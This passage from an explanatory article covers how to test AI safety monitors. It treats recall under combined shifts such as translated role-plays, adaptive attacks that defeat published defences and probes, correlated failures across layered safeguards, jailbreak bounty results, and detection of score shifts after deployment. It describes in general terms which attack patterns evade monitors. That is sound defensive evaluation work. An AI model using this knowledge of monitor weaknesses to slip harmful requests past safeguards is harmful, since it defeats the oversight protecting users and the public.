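The worst cell's measured recall tends to be lower than its true recall, as it does for cells that advance from a screening stage. If all 24 cells had a true recall of 60% and each was tested on 400 cases, the lowest measured recall would average about 55%. The tester should measure the worst cell again with new base requests and report both results.

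### What to report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and the recall for each kind of attack at a stated, low false positive rate. For a combined-shift test, a full report includes:

- the threshold, the calibration data and the false positive rate the tester was aiming for;
- the recall in every cell, with its interval and the number of separate base requests;
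- the worst cell, including the result of measuring it again;
- the false positive rate in every cell, from benign cases with the same shifts;
- the cells that the tester didn't run, by name;
- the overestimate, with the prediction rule.

For the invented test, suppose the tester also ran 1,000 benign cases in each cell. The main table would be:

| Cell | Recall (95% interval) | False positive rate (95% interval) |
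|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% (96–99%) | 1% (0.5–1.8%) |
| Translated | 90% (87–93%) | 3% (2.1–4.3%) |
| Role-play | 85% (81–88%) | 2% (1.3–3.1%) |
| Translated and in a role-play | 60% (55–65%) | 8% (6.5–9.8%) |

The combined cell is the worst on both measures, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests would raise an already high false positive rate. The worst-shift rule overestimates the combined cell's recall by 25 points, multiplication by 18 and addition by 17. The probit scale is almost exact, and the log-odds scale underestimates it by 9 points. The list of untested cells would include every other language and role-play template, all encodings and long conversations, and any combination of three shifts.

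## Attackers who adapt and monitors used in layers

In the invented test of translation and role-play, the monitor's recall was 98% on plain requests, 90% on translated ones, 85% on role-plays and 60% on translated role-plays. Weighted equally, the four cells average 83%. If 90% of harmful requests were plain, 6% translated, 3% role-plays and 1% translated role-plays, the average would be 97%. An attacker who had discovered the weakness would send only translated role-plays, and the monitor would catch 60% of them.

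Attackers can also search outside the grid. They can try a language the tester left out, or keep rewording a story until it gets past the monitor. No choice of weights can correct for this, because the grid has no results for those cases.

### Average, worst-cell and adaptive results

| Measure | What the tester calculates | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | Recall across the cells, weighted by how often each occurs | How much harmful traffic the monitor catches when nobody is trying to evade it |
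| Worst-cell recall | The lowest recall of any cell, measured again on new requests | How well the monitor does against someone who makes one attempt with the most effective combination in the grid |
| Adaptive success rate | The share of requests that an attacker gets past the monitor by revising failed attempts | How well the monitor resists that attacker with that amount of effort |

Worst-cell recall is measured with one attempt per request, but real attackers can make more. If each new wording of a translated role-play had an independent 40% chance of getting through, at least one of three wordings would get through 78% of the time. Wordings of the same request aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, for every request, at least one of Bassani and Sanchez's 84 jailbreak templates got past Llama Guard 3 8B.

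Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. These rates measure attacks on protected systems, and many of the defences weren't monitors. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap for a group of defences that included PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector. They did best against fixed attacks, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of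 the time.

When an attacker searches for a weakness in a monitor and finds none, the monitor may still have weaknesses that the attacker lacked the time or information to find. The tester should therefore report who or what searched, how many attempts they had, and whether they could see the monitor's scores or only whether it blocked them. The tester should also state whether success meant getting past the monitor or obtaining real help from the model.

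### Searching for a probe's failures

In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) ran this kind of search on a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, in which somebody could suffer serious harm or gain a great deal. In each of 20 rounds, a language model wrote several conversations meant to fool the probe, and a second model judged whether each one was really high-stakes. The attacking model then received feedback on which attempts had worked, but it had no access to the probe's internal workings.

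The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in the first round and in the second half of the search.

| Attacking model | Misses, first round | Misses, second half | False positives, first round | False positives, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 21.6% |
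| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 7.3% |

The probe had an average AUROC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because the attacking models wrote their own cases. For the same reason, 63.6% measures how well GPT-5 had learned to produce misses, not the probe's miss rate on any natural population of conversations.

A developer may learn more from the types of failure than from the failure rates. The probe missed important administrative tasks described in a bland, procedural tone, and serious problems that the user only hinted at. It wrongly flagged trivial purchases surrounded by alarming legal language, and classroom exercises about serious subjects. The probe evidently relied partly on tone and vocabulary, so a tester could add shifts in both to a grid.

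Results from such searches are hard to repeat. Gemma produced misses in 78% of its attempts in one run and in none in two others. The paper reports two success rates for GPT-5 against a probe on Qwen3 8B in medical conversations, 46% in one place and 80% in another, each from a single run. Some of the second model's labels were also debatable. Blandfort and Graham recommend several short searches over one long one, because the attacking models tended to settle on a strategy within the first few rounds.

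The medical result comes from an experiment in which the attacking model had to stay within one scenario. Someone testing combined shifts could similarly restrict the attacker to one cell at a time, for example by accepting only translated role-plays. Running the search several times per cell, with the same number of attempts each time, would show which combinations are easiest for an adaptive attacker.

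### Why layers fail together

Many operators use several monitors so that one can catch what another misses, an approach that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces to nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Multiplying the monitors' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. In that case, two layers that each miss 31% of attacks would both miss 0.31 × 0.31, or 9.6%.

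That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that half of all attacks are easy to detect and half are hard. Each layer misses 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, which averages to 31%. Even if the layers are independent within each half, the share that both miss is

½ × (0.02 × 0.02) + ½ × (0.60 × 0.60) = 18.0%

or nearly twice the estimate. The general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use for pairs of safeguards, is

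joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In this example ρ is 0.39.

More layers help less than expected. A third layer like the first two would cut the joint miss rate to 3.0% if failures were independent, but here it cuts it only to 10.8%, because almost all the remaining attacks are hard ones. *SAGE* (2026) describes a limiting case in which a common cause makes every layer fail at once. Adding layers then can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of that cause. Such causes include an encoding that none of the layers can read, as well as shared training data, base models and policies.

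A combined shift can also defeat two layers that have different weaknesses. Suppose a text classifier misses 60% of translated requests and 2% of all others, while a probe misses 60% of requests in long contexts and 2% of all others. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each combination of translation status and context length.

| Cell | Classifier misses | Probe misses | Both miss |
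|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Translated | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Long context | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Translated, in a long context | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Tests of each shift alone make this pair look excellent, because one layer catches most of the attacks the other misses. Adding the recall losses from the separate shifts gives a predicted recall of 97.6% for the combined shift, but the actual figure is 64%. A check for correlated failures might not reveal the problem. If the four cells are equally common, each layer misses 31% of attacks overall and both miss 9.6%, as expected if their failures were independent. The tester has to measure how often both layers miss attacks in the combined cell.

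*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they run, and measured how often they missed the same examples. The test used 1,119 written examples, 560 of which described actions that a monitor should block. Two prompted language models each missed 10.5% of these 560. Both models missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference. Hand-written text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

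Adding simple rules is not enough, though. The rules missed 52.9% of examples about cloud computing and other subjects they didn't cover. Adding rules for the cloud then cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that three language models together had missed. On a set of risky code from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and models missed the same ones more often. So layers can fail nearly independently on familiar cases and much less so after a shift. None of Yang's tests included an adaptive attacker, who could look for actions that both kinds of monitor miss.

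### Testing the layers together

To measure joint failures, a tester should send the same cases to every layer and record every score, even when an earlier layer has already flagged the case. For each cell, the tester can then calculate how often each layer misses, how often all of them miss, and how far that joint miss rate differs from the product of the layers' individual miss rates. In a cascade, the tester also needs to run the second stage on requests that the first stage clears, to learn what the second stage would have caught.

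Estimating how often all layers miss the same harmful request takes many cases, because such joint misses can be rare. With 400 harmful requests and a joint miss rate of 1%, the tester would expect only four joint misses, too few for a precise estimate. The tester also needs to run the layers together on benign requests. If either of two layers can block a request, their combined false positive rate can be as high as the sum of their separate rates.

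These measurements still don't show how the assembled system performs under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak protections of its own. They attacked each safeguard separately, then attacked the whole set. With the guardrail model excluded, because it did most of the blocking, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of the other six safeguards in the separate attacks, and 57% succeeded when the six were attacked together. The strongest of the six alone let through 65%, so layering helped, but less than the separate results suggested.

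Randomness in the attack search may explain part of this gap. With no safeguard present, the search succeeded on 74% of requests, but the published correlation between runs implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. That 7-point drop comes only from randomness in the search. The four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had gaps of 7 to 9 points, so randomness could explain most of those gaps too. Comparing lists of successes from separate attacks therefore makes layers look more complementary than they are.

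The combined safeguards also refused more harmless requests than expected. The system failed to answer 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one safeguard when each ran alone, and 83 when all seven ran together. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the combination caused refusals that no single safeguard did.

Attackers can also exploit the structure of a layered system. *STACK* (2025) showed that staged attacks can defeat a pipeline one component at a time.

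### A layered system in use

Anthropic built its cascade of a probe and a trained classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues chose this pairing partly because the layers seemed complementary. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging a probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. However, the correlation between scores doesn't measure the share of attacks that both layers miss.

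Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability was one that answered at least six of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The results for four successive systems were:

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
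|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the first. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. If attempts were independent, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes all three earlier results. Some of the target questions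 and the rewards also changed between tests.

The results of adaptive attacks on the cascade of two classifiers depended on the attacker. Participants in the reward programme found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. They recommend testing the whole system, because testing the monitor's scores alone would miss such faults.

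### Checks after deployment

An operator can look for new shifts by watching the monitor's scores in live traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests a detector that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from ordinary traffic. For every possible score, the detector calculates the share of each group at or below that score. It raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a preset limit. The detector requires no labels, which operators rarely have in real time.

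When the test inserted real jailbreaks after 500 benign prompts, the detector detected them in 17 of 20 runs, after an average of 33 prompts. It missed the 22 texts with suffixes optimised to fool the target classifier in 38 of 40 runs, because they scored as safe as benign prompts. The 40 runs reused the same texts, and the test software had cut off the attacking part of four of them, so 38 in 40 isn't a reliable estimate of how often such attacks would go undetected. But any detector that uses only the monitor's scores will have trouble with attacks that make harmful requests score like ordinary ones.

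The successful runs were also easier than real use, because the traffic switched abruptly from benign prompts to jailbreaks. In a simulation with mixed traffic, jailbreaks had to make up about 20% of messages before the detector detected them 80% of the time, so one careful attacker among a million users would never trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the benign traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the alarm threshold on similar traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

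A second classifier can help catch attacks that target the first. The target classifier scored 49 attacked prompts as safe. Comparing its scores with Llama Guard's exposed 37 of them, and comparing its scores with another small classifier's exposed 46. But an attacker who knows about the second classifier can try to fool both. In a test on two closely related classifiers, an attacker with access to both succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful.

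An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether recall has fallen. To find out, the operator has to label some of the new traffic. That sample should include conversations the monitor didn't flag, because the most dangerous attacks may cause no alarm.

### Does adaptive testing make grids unnecessary?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attacks. Fixed tests have misled many developers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how. One of their safeguards, which looks for improbable text, blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-optimised suffix but none of 100 fluent attacks. It would have scored perfectly on a grid containing only the suffix attack. Developers can also train a monitor on the cases in a known grid until it passes, without making it much harder to evade.

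Results from adaptive attacks can be hard to compare and explain. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they used different attacks and benchmarks. If an updated monitor does better against red teamers, the cause could be the update, a less skilled team or chance. A successful attack may also contain five changes, only two of which matter. A fixed set of attacks like FAR.AI's makes it easier to compare systems.

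The case for relying on either red teaming or good grid results alone is therefore weak. Poor recall in one cell is enough to show that a monitor has a weakness, but a determined attacker may still succeed against a monitor with good recall in every cell. An operator who wants to claim that such an attacker will fail needs adaptive tests of the whole system. A grid is more informative for an operator who mainly wants to know whether the monitor works for users who write in Swahili or paste in long documents.

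The two methods also work well together. Red teamers can start from the weakest cells so they don't rediscover known problems. When they find an attack that works, the tester can remove its changes one at a time, apply each version to new harmful and benign requests, and add the results to the grid. If the attack uses three changes, eight cells are enough to show which changes are necessary.
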